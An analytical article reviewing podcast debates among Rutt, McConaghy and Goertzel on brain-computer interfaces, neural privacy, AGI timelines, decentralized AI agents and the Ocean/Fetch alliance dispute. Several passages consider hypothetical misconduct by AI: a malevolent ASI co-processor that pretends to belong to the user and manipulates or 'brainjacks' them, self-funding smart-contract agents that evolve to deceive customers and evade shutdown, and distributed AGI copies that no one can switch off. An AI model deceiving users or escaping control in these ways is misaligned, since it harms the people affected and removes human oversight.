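Users improve with practice. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports that the faster typist in the finger study went from 30–40 characters a minute to 110 while the decoder's design stayed the same. This supports McConaghy's belief that brains adapt to new channels, although it was still slower than typing on a phone.

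These devices only read from the brain, and users get the computer's answers through their eyes and ears. McConaghy also wants the co-processor to send information into the brain. Neuralink is working on an implant called Blindsight, with 1,680 channels for stimulating the visual cortex, according to Neurotech Reports. It is meant to give blind people some sight, which is far short of passing ideas into the brain.

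Very few people have any of this. Neuralink had 21 participants worldwide in January 2026, up from 12 the previous September, according to a Reuters report quoted by Human Progress. Seven of them had their operations at one London hospital, according to UCLH's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*.

### What headsets can do

Without surgery the results are much worse. The best come from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields and normally requires a shielded room. In a typical test, volunteers listen to an audiobook and software predicts which words they heard. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) reports 22.3% accuracy when the software decodes neighbouring words together and 9.5% when it decodes each word separately, even though it is given the time at which the listener heard each one. The system described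 in *Technical Report on RUNE* (Yang and Duan, 2026) puts the right word among its ten best guesses 64% of the time. Another team tried to reconstruct whole sentences, using ten hours of recordings from each person, and got 65.8% of the characters wrong (*Brain-to-Language Decoding*, 2026).

EEG would fit in a headset but captures less. In one test of matching brain signals to audio, the right answer was among the top ten for 70.7% of MEG recordings and 25.7% of EEG recordings, according to *Thought-deciphering via EEG-to-text alignment* (2026). The volunteers in the listening tests were also hearing someone else's words, whereas silent messaging requires a device to detect words the wearer composes, without advance information about when they will occur.

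McConaghy proposed using near-infrared light to get around the weakness of EEG. The light passes a short way through the skull, far enough to reach the visual cortex at the back of the head, and can be used to track blood flow. He said researchers could already detect the image a person was thinking of, and even which film it came from. Rutt suspected that the light reaches only V1, where the cortex begins processing what the eyes see, and that a language of pictures would need deep implants.

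Research partly supports McConaghy. Scientists have used dense arrays of infrared sensors to identify which of several film clips a person was watching. But picking a clip from a short list is much easier than drawing a picture that somebody has imagined. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI and brain interfaces, mentions rough reconstructions of video, but those came from fMRI scanners, which fill a room.

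Rutt may have been too dismissive of V1, since its map of the visual field could reveal a picture's layout. He was right that near-infrared could not support the fast exchange he had in mind. The stronger reason is that blood flow takes several seconds to respond to brain activity, so no improvement in the sensors would allow a new image every 25 milliseconds. Exchanging pictures at that speed needs electrical or magnetic signals, and fine detail probably needs implants.

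### Privacy of thought

When Rutt asked what would stop people from accepting implants, McConaghy put privacy first. People can now be almost certain that nobody is listening to their thoughts, a freedom called cognitive liberty. They could lose it with an interface that records brain signals and may send them over the internet, where governments, technology companies, criminals or a jealous partner could get hold of them.

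Today's decoders give some protection because they need the user's help. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes an fMRI decoder that required long training on each person and failed when people deliberately thought about something else. A Stanford team that decoded inner speech from implants made its system start only when the participant thought the passphrase "chitty chitty bang bang". The man in Card and colleagues' study could turn on a privacy mode that stopped the recording. The first protection could weaken as decoders improve, and the other two depend on the manufacturer continuing to provide them.

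McConaghy proposed adapting a rule from Bitcoin, which his slides give as "Not your keys, not your thoughts". A bitcoin is an entry in a shared record, and only someone who has the right key, a long secret number, can move it. With brain data, the key would unlock an encrypted recording. A company could store the recording without being able to read it, and the owner could decide who else can read it.

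Thoughts, unlike coins, can be copied, so once an employer or an AI company has read a recording, holding the key no longer keeps it secret. The decoder also normally has to work on unencrypted signals, so whoever controls its software can see them. A key also doesn't protect people if their employer requires them to wear the headset, or if a court or a violent partner forces them to unlock the file.

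*Superintelligence, Superintimate* recommends decoding signals on the device, so that raw recordings never leave it unencrypted. That would close the largest gap and needs no blockchain, but the company that runs a language model could still read silent questions sent to the model. McConaghy, whose own company applies the same principle to data, said there was no full solution yet.

Existing laws cover part of the problem. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and in 2023 its supreme court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's data. In 2024 Colorado and California added neural data to their consumer privacy laws. Colorado's law applies when a company uses the data to identify someone, which decoding a message may not involve. California's law excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so it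 may not cover the eye-tracking that McConaghy's first products would use. Both laws regulate businesses, but McConaghy most feared surveillance by governments. According to Ross Dawson's *Report from Neurotechnology Summit 2025*, participants thought legislation was too slow to deal with the problem alone and wanted manufacturers to collect less data.

### An enemy inside the interface

Rutt then combined the earlier point that hackers succeed by manipulating people with McConaghy's earlier wish to connect people's brains to computers. An ASI limited to words and images has to persuade its victim, but one that can stimulate neurons directly might be able to make the person do anything.

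McConaghy replied that the brain would exchange far more information with its co-processor than the co-processor would with the outside world. The brain would constantly correct the co-processor, and if the co-processor really were part of the person, it would make no sense to talk of being hacked by it. He then conceded that the co-processor might only pretend to be part of the person, and convince the brain. Rutt said that was exactly what he would do if he were a malevolent ASI.

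Rutt had the stronger argument here. A narrow connection to the outside does not keep attackers out, because a small piece of malicious code can change how a large system behaves. Makers of today's implants already have to guard against this, since many devices receive software updates by radio. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* discusses the danger of "brainjacking", in which an attacker alters the stimulation a patient receives. McConaghy's other argument assumes that the co-processor is still aligned, which an attacker would try to change.

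The danger depends heavily on whether the device can write to the brain. An attacker who took over a read-only speech implant could steal the user's words or display false ones, but the user could see the false words and object. If the attacker can also alter what the user perceives or wants, that check fails. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* concludes that nobody should give an AI they do not trust read and write access to human brains. A cautious designer would therefore keep the interface read-only for as long as possible, but then the co-processor could hardly merge with its owner the way McConaghy hopes.

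Rutt also thought a hostile intelligence might emerge from exchanges among millions of co-processors, each attached to somebody's brain. He was drawing on an idea he and his friend Jordan Hall had years earlier, of personal software agents that would book restaurants and rearrange appointments with one another. The scenario is more speculative, and McConaghy did not take it up.

### The skateboard and the Lamborghini

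Rutt's other objection was that even if the link is safe and every co-processor stays loyal, an AI that has to keep pace with a brain may fall far behind one that doesn't. People would then have control of the slower AI but not the faster one.

McConaghy agreed that this was the risk, but replied that people start with more resources. The first independent AIs to reach human level would own very little at that point. They might trick people out of some resources, but people with co-processors would control much more, and their advantage would grow as more people connected themselves. Even so, he called it an open question whether people would have a fighting chance.

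People do control the resources, but McConaghy's argument requires that people with implants control them. Most AI chips belong to companies that are building AI without any link to a brain, and they will keep buying chips for it as long as it earns more than AI linked to a brain. An independent AI can therefore gain computing power without owning anything. McConaghy's comparison with Bitcoin has the same flaw. He said Bitcoin already owns the world's largest computing power, but miners own those machines and can switch them off.

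The commenter on *We have to Upgrade* thinks brain interfaces would let people keep up with AGI for a few weeks or months at most. AI research would keep improving the machine half of each human-machine pair while the brain stayed much the same, until the pair was in effect an AI. On this view, enhancement is useful mainly before AGI arrives, if it helps people make better decisions about the first powerful systems. This aim is more modest than McConaghy's and more plausible, because a few enhanced researchers could be useful without billions of people having implants. Another commenter doubts that even this could happen in time, since nobody yet knows how to raise human intelligence significantly.

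### What the chess teams showed

Rutt ended with a reason for hope. He said that for about 18 years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of people and computers could reliably beat any computer playing alone. He thought something similar might happen with ASI, although the 18 years might shrink to 1.8 at the speed of modern computing.

Rutt's figure is too precise. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and in 1998 Kasparov played the first well-known game of "advanced chess", in which each player has a computer. Most of the evidence comes from a few open tournaments. Two American amateurs with ordinary computers won the first, in 2005, and by 2017 a program had finished ahead of all the human-computer teams in one such event. The teams' advantage may have lasted about as long as Rutt said, but there were too few contests to show that they won reliably throughout that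 period or when the advantage ended.

McConaghy liked the comparison because he had seen the same thing in chip design. His first company's software generated new circuits on its own, and engineers rejected many of them for reasons the simulator did not account for. The product worked better once engineers could guide it. He concluded that people have knowledge of the world that nobody has yet written down for the machine. They also hold the password that releases $50 million to manufacture a chip.

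The engineers' knowledge makes the chip better, but a machine may acquire that knowledge. The password only gives people a veto, and they lose it once they decide that typing the password in person is too slow.

By December 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Programmers and mathematicians still guided much of this work and checked the results, so in many fields the period of cooperation that Rutt hoped for had not ended. But they worked with keyboards and screens, as the chess teams did. Their success suggests that human judgment can still improve on a machine's, but not that a faster connection to the brain would make the advantage last longer.

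## October 2024: forecasts, AI agents and the decentralized route to AGI

Eight months after presenting bci/acc as a way to keep up with a superintelligence, McConaghy returned to The Jim Rutt Show with Ben Goertzel to discuss how to build one. Their two projects, together with Fetch.ai, were part of the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, which hoped to produce AGI and then ASI on networks that no single company owns.

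### One token, three organizations

SingularityNET let developers offer AI services over a shared network, Fetch did much the same for software agents, and Ocean controlled access to data. The three projects combined their tokens, but their foundations kept their own leaders, staff and money. Rutt compared this to three companies that replace their shares with one shared stock and otherwise operate as before. According to *Fetch.ai, Singularitynet and Ocean Protocol Unite to Create the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024), holders could swap each SingularityNET or Ocean token for about 0.433 FET, Fetch's token, at a fixed rate with no deadline. Together, the tokens were worth $7.5 billion when the projects announced the plan in March 2024, and about $4.2 billion by the time of the podcast.

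McConaghy wanted the financial weight of a bigger token and some of the scale advantages of large AI companies. Goertzel wanted a shared token because he thought it would finally give him and McConaghy an incentive to work together, which they had talked about for years but had always been too busy to do.

### When AGI and ASI would arrive

McConaghy expected AGI in three to six years and ASI one to three years later. That puts AGI between late 2027 and late 2030, and ASI between late 2028 and late 2033. He admitted that he got six to ten years for AGI when he reasoned cautiously. But he thought scale alone might be enough to reach AGI, because so much money was going into chips and power stations.

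He based the second step, from AGI to ASI, on AI capacity, which he said had grown about tenfold a year for the past five to seven years, with better algorithms contributing about as much as hardware and data. At that rate, it would be a thousand times greater after three more years. He also cited a technology industry rule of thumb that a product ten times better often does something new, while one that is 50% better is the same product with a longer battery life. He reasoned that a system ten times as capable as an AGI might count as an ASI, and one a thousand times as capable certainly would.

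The multiplication is right, but McConaghy treated computing power and intelligence as one quantity. Computing power is an input, and a system's intelligence need not grow at the same rate as its inputs. For example, he said later in the conversation that ten times more data cuts a model's errors by a factor of two to four. At that rate, a thousand times more data would cut them by a factor of 8 to 64. That might be enough to get from AGI to ASI, but nobody knows how large an improvement is needed. He also assumed that the tenfold growth would continue for years after AGI arrived.

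Goertzel's forecast was almost the same. If he had to bet, he would choose 2029, the date the futurist Ray Kurzweil got by extending trends in computing power. He thought his own project, OpenCog Hyperon, could get there in two years, by October 2026. He later gave Shapira the 2029 date again in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. Goertzel expects ASI within months or years of AGI because a human-level AGI could do AI research. It would first improve its own software, then design new chips and factories, which take longer to build. This argument is better than McConaghy's because it describes how the improvement would happen.

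Rutt also expected a quick second step because of the weaknesses in human memory he described in February. A machine that could hold a whole book in memory at once would already be far ahead of humans.

The best-known measure of progress since then comes from the evaluation group METR. It estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, which is almost exactly tenfold a year. This is growth in what models can do, not in the computing power behind them. Public models had reached up to 27 hours, and another three years at that rate would bring them to 27,000 hours, or about thirteen years of full-time work.

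METR's estimate of how fast task lengths are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the lengths themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the task lengths 2.3 times too long or too short. Work inside a company is also messier than a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections of METR's measure with what OpenAI and Google report about their own staff's use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap is growing. McConaghy's tenfold growth therefore looks right for tests but too fast for ordinary work.

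Goertzel's mechanism may have started early. METR also studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. If that is right, AI began to speed up its own development before anyone agreed that it was an AGI, and the interval between AGI and ASI could be short or hard to identify. McConaghy's earliest date for AGI is still ten months away, so his forecast hasn't failed, and it looks less far-fetched than it did in 2024.

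### The teenager and the driverless car

Rutt was less sure about the first step because people learn to drive with far less practice than self-driving cars. A 16-year-old with an IQ of 90 can learn to drive in a week, and is a fairly good driver after a year and perhaps a thousand miles. Companies had spent tens of billions of dollars and driven millions of road miles and hundreds of billions of simulated miles to develop cars that, he said, still needed somebody in an office to step in every five minutes.

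The cars have since become much better. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs a public driverless taxi service in several American cities. Its cars have covered more than 100 million miles without a driver, and the company reports that they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance.

Rutt's example still shows that machines learn inefficiently, because 100 million miles is 100,000 times his teenager's 1,000, but it no longer shows that they drive badly. The comparison is unfair to the cars, because the teenager already has sixteen years' experience of how people and objects move before the first lesson. Yet applying old knowledge to a new task is much of what Goertzel means by general intelligence, and the cars' makers have had to use data to make up for the lack of that ability.

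Goertzel replied that driving is a bad setting for learning because mistakes kill people. He had noticed the same thing with his humanoid robots. A robot that cares for the elderly has to be careful about everything it says, while one that sings in a rock band can fall over on stage and the audience may enjoy it. A real AGI could learn somewhere safe and then apply its knowledge to driving. He added that people once thought chess, Go and conversation each required general intelligence, but machines had managed all three without it.

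He thought driverless cars were improving exponentially, and recalled that the first DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for such vehicles, had taken place in about 2015. It was held in 2004, and no vehicle finished. The field's progress since then had therefore taken twenty years rather than nine, so it was slower than he suggested.

McConaghy's answer to the data problem came from chip design. His software ran a few simulations, built a model from them, and used the model to choose which simulations to run next. With 10,000 well-chosen runs, it could match the accuracy of a billion random ones. But the method depends on an accurate simulator, and engineers have good equations for transistors but not for what a driver does at a construction site. Rutt had also already included simulated miles in his complaint.

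### Superhuman in a few areas

The three men then realised they might be arguing about the wrong threshold. McConaghy said human intelligence is one small point in a very large space of possible minds, so a superintelligence need not resemble a person or pass through a human-like stage. He imagined a superhuman but harmless system that does nothing except forecast the weather for every square kilometre of the planet, far better than anything today.

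Rutt's version could do harm even if it couldn't learn to drive in a week. It could beat the stock market, manufacture drones cheaply and coordinate them in swarms that defeat any conventional army. McConaghy agreed and said narrow AI had already changed history, because chip-design software had driven decades of improvement in computers.

The chip software is a weaker precedent than he made it sound. It is far better than people at laying out circuits, but engineers decide what to build, and the software has no money or weapons. Rutt's system is frightening because its three skills supply one another, with money from the market paying for the factory and the factory making the army. A person could also be directing all of it. Goertzel went further in his debate with Shapira, saying that even AI below human level could kill a large part of humanity if somebody connected faulty code to the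 most powerful weapons.

This makes the date of AGI less useful as a deadline for safety. Even if Rutt is right that AI that learns like a teenager is decades away, dangerous systems could still appear this decade. Goertzel nevertheless preferred to build human-like AI first, because researchers know something about how human minds work and he thought a machine that resembled us would be more likely to feel empathy for us.

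### Contracts that die when the money runs out

The alliance's products were software agents. McConaghy complained that most "agents" companies now sell are relabeled language models on somebody's server. He used the word in something closer to its older sense in AI research, a program that pursues a goal on its own, and he also wanted each agent to have its own wallet. This is a smaller-scale version of his 2019 AI DAO idea.

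He gave the example of a thousand smart contracts on Ethereum, each slightly different. Every operation costs a fee, known as gas. A contract that cannot pay for its gas dies, and one that makes a profit produces offspring. This is an evolutionary algorithm, the kind of program he had used for years to design circuits. In circuit design, the engineer specifies what counts as a good circuit, and the program keeps the candidates that score best. The contracts in his example are selected only by their wallet balances, without anyone specifying what counts as a good contract.

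Selection would then favour whatever earns more than it costs. That includes providing a useful service cheaply. It also includes deceiving customers, exploiting flaws in other contracts, and paying people to keep the servers running. A small advantage is enough. Suppose that one contract in the thousand finds a trick that gives it 10% more offspring per generation than the rest. If p is the share of the population that uses the trick after n generations, then

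p / (1 − p) = (1/999) × 1.1ⁿ,

and the trick reaches half the population after about 73 generations. At one generation a day that takes less than eleven weeks. Nothing in the sum depends on whether the trick helps anyone, and nobody needs to have intended it.

The gas fee removes agents that fail but leaves the successful ones, which would be the dangerous ones. These agents are still vulnerable because they need ordinary servers, although an agent with money can rent from another host if one refuses it.

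McConaghy described all this as a "pretty cool" opportunity. On The Jim Rutt Show in February, he had warned that nobody would be able to unplug an AI that had spread over many computers, and had given this as a reason to connect people's brains to machines. The same mix of enthusiasm and concern appears in his slides, which list "sovereign agents" among the three threads he wants to combine to reshape the cosmos and close with the prediction that superintelligence "will be sovereign". He may think such agents are coming anyway and that it is better for friendly people to build them, which would explain why he works on them but wouldn't make them easier to stop. Goertzel counted it as a benefit that an AGI on a decentralized network would have copies running in many countries and no single company responsible for it, but this would also be the main difficulty for anybody trying to shut it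 down.

### Incentives and spilled sugar

Rutt asked how much real work these networks did. McConaghy said that Ocean's newest product, Predictoor, handled about $100 million a month. It pays people for forecasts, such as whether Bitcoin will be higher or lower in five minutes. Ocean had also released software that people could run to join its network, and about 24,000 copies were running after six weeks. Both figures measure activity more than usefulness, because the monthly volume counts a token every time it changes hands, and people may run the software because they expect a reward.

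Goertzel acknowledged that no crypto network, even the largest, was used much outside decentralized finance, in which people trade and lend cryptocurrencies without a bank. He said some music programs on SingularityNET had hundreds of thousands of users but were not leaders in their field. Neither his network nor Fetch's, he said, had yet produced any impressive intelligence from agents working together.

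McConaghy thought it was unfair to leave out finance. In Argentina, where inflation was 100% a year, he had paid his hotel every week from a backpack full of cash and saw why people there wanted digital dollars. This is a good example of a use for crypto, but it has little to do with AGI.

Rutt also complained that the many proposals he had looked into for distributed social networks and search engines were slow, expensive to run and harder to use than conventional ones. Goertzel accepted that decentralized systems still had these problems. He planned to build an AI so much better than the big companies' models that nobody would care where it ran. That would work, but customers would be choosing the AI for its quality, not because it was decentralized.

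McConaghy claimed more broadly that incentives are the "superpower" of decentralized technology. His model was Bitcoin, as in 2019, and he thought people could use the same kind of payments to obtain data, computing power and energy for AI.

But Bitcoin's mining chips can make only one kind of guess, so they cannot train a neural network. Predictoor is a sensible next step because anyone can check after five minutes whether a forecast was right, which avoids the trouble Ocean had in 2019 with paying for "relevant" data. There is no equally simple test of whether a contribution brings AGI closer. AI companies also offer incentives, in the form of salaries and shares, and have attracted far more money and talent with them than blockchain projects have.

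Rutt asked whether incentives could direct attention so that intelligence emerges, meaning that simple parts interact to produce behavior nobody designed. McConaghy answered that incentives were enough. Rutt said incentives alone might produce a crowd of ants eating spilled sugar, and those ants might never build a starship. He had worked on evolutionary computing for almost thirty years and found emergence hard to understand even in toy worlds.

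Goertzel replied that engineers had made today's neural networks work without understanding them, and that an ant colony does show emergence, since it organizes and preserves itself. But it cannot keep turning itself into something new, which he thought AGI would also need to do. This reply concedes most of Rutt's point, because payments can keep a colony busy without giving it that ability. Goertzel himself expected AGI to come from a system that his own team designed, with the network growing around it, rather than from emergence.

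### What became of the alliance

Ocean left on 9 October 2025, a year after the podcast. The Block reported that Ocean said it wanted its own funding and token, and that it planned to use profits from companies spun out of its technology to buy back and destroy its tokens. According to Forkast, Ocean blamed pressure from Fetch over converting tokens, and the partners had trouble combining very different software.

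The Superintelligence Alliance said in a statement that its board had taken the preliminary view that Ocean had broken its contract, and had suspended the system for swapping tokens. The suspension came about eighteen months after the founding announcement, which had promised that holders could still swap ten years later.

The larger dispute was over 661 million Ocean tokens that the project had set aside for its community. In June 2025 they were transferred to Ocean Expeditions, a Cayman Islands company whose only director was Ocean's co-founder Bruce Pon, and on 1 July they were converted into about 286 million FET. By October, 81% of all Ocean tokens had been swapped, more than half of them in this one transaction. CryptoSlate reported that Fetch's lawsuit against Ocean and its founders alleges that about 263 million FET, more than a tenth of the circulating supply, then went on the market.

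The two sides disagree about who owned the tokens and how much the sales raised. Bubblemaps (2025), which traces blockchain payments, put the sales at over $100 million. Superintelligence Alliance's *To the ASI & Ocean Communities* gives Ocean's figure as $22.4 million and questions whether the community ever voted for the conversion. Ocean says the tokens belonged to Ocean Expeditions, which had never signed the merger agreement. In late October Cointelegraph reported that Ocean would return about $120 million in FET to settle the matter, but Fetch sued eleven days later. The court has not found that McConaghy or the other defendants did anything wrong. The latest step Law360 reports is the founders' request in February 2026 to dismiss the case.

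Even on Ocean's account, the episode counts against the idea that incentives are enough. A common token gave every partner a reason to want a high price, but it also gave large holders a reason to sell before the others. Goertzel had hoped the token would bring the teams together, but they were consulting lawyers within fifteen months of the first swaps.

The remaining partners have carried on, but there is little sign yet of the network that was supposed to overtake the big companies. Developers were still testing the partners' planned blockchain when Forkast described it. In September 2026 a thief used a few keys from the alliance's systems to override rules that thousands of computers were enforcing, taking 8.7 million FET and creating hundreds of millions of counterfeit tokens belonging to other projects. Toon (2026), in *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET*,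 put the profit at about $2.25 million and reported a warning that most of the signing keys had still not been replaced.

McConaghy has kept to bci/acc. He gave his next long interview on it on 4 August 2025, according to AI Podcast Picks' *Decentralised compute and merging with AI*, five weeks after the conversion and two months before Ocean left the alliance. He spoke for two hours on the podcast Audio Tokens, which summarized his position as "If you can't beat 'em, join 'em." He also discussed Ocean, the alliance and what crypto could do for AI.
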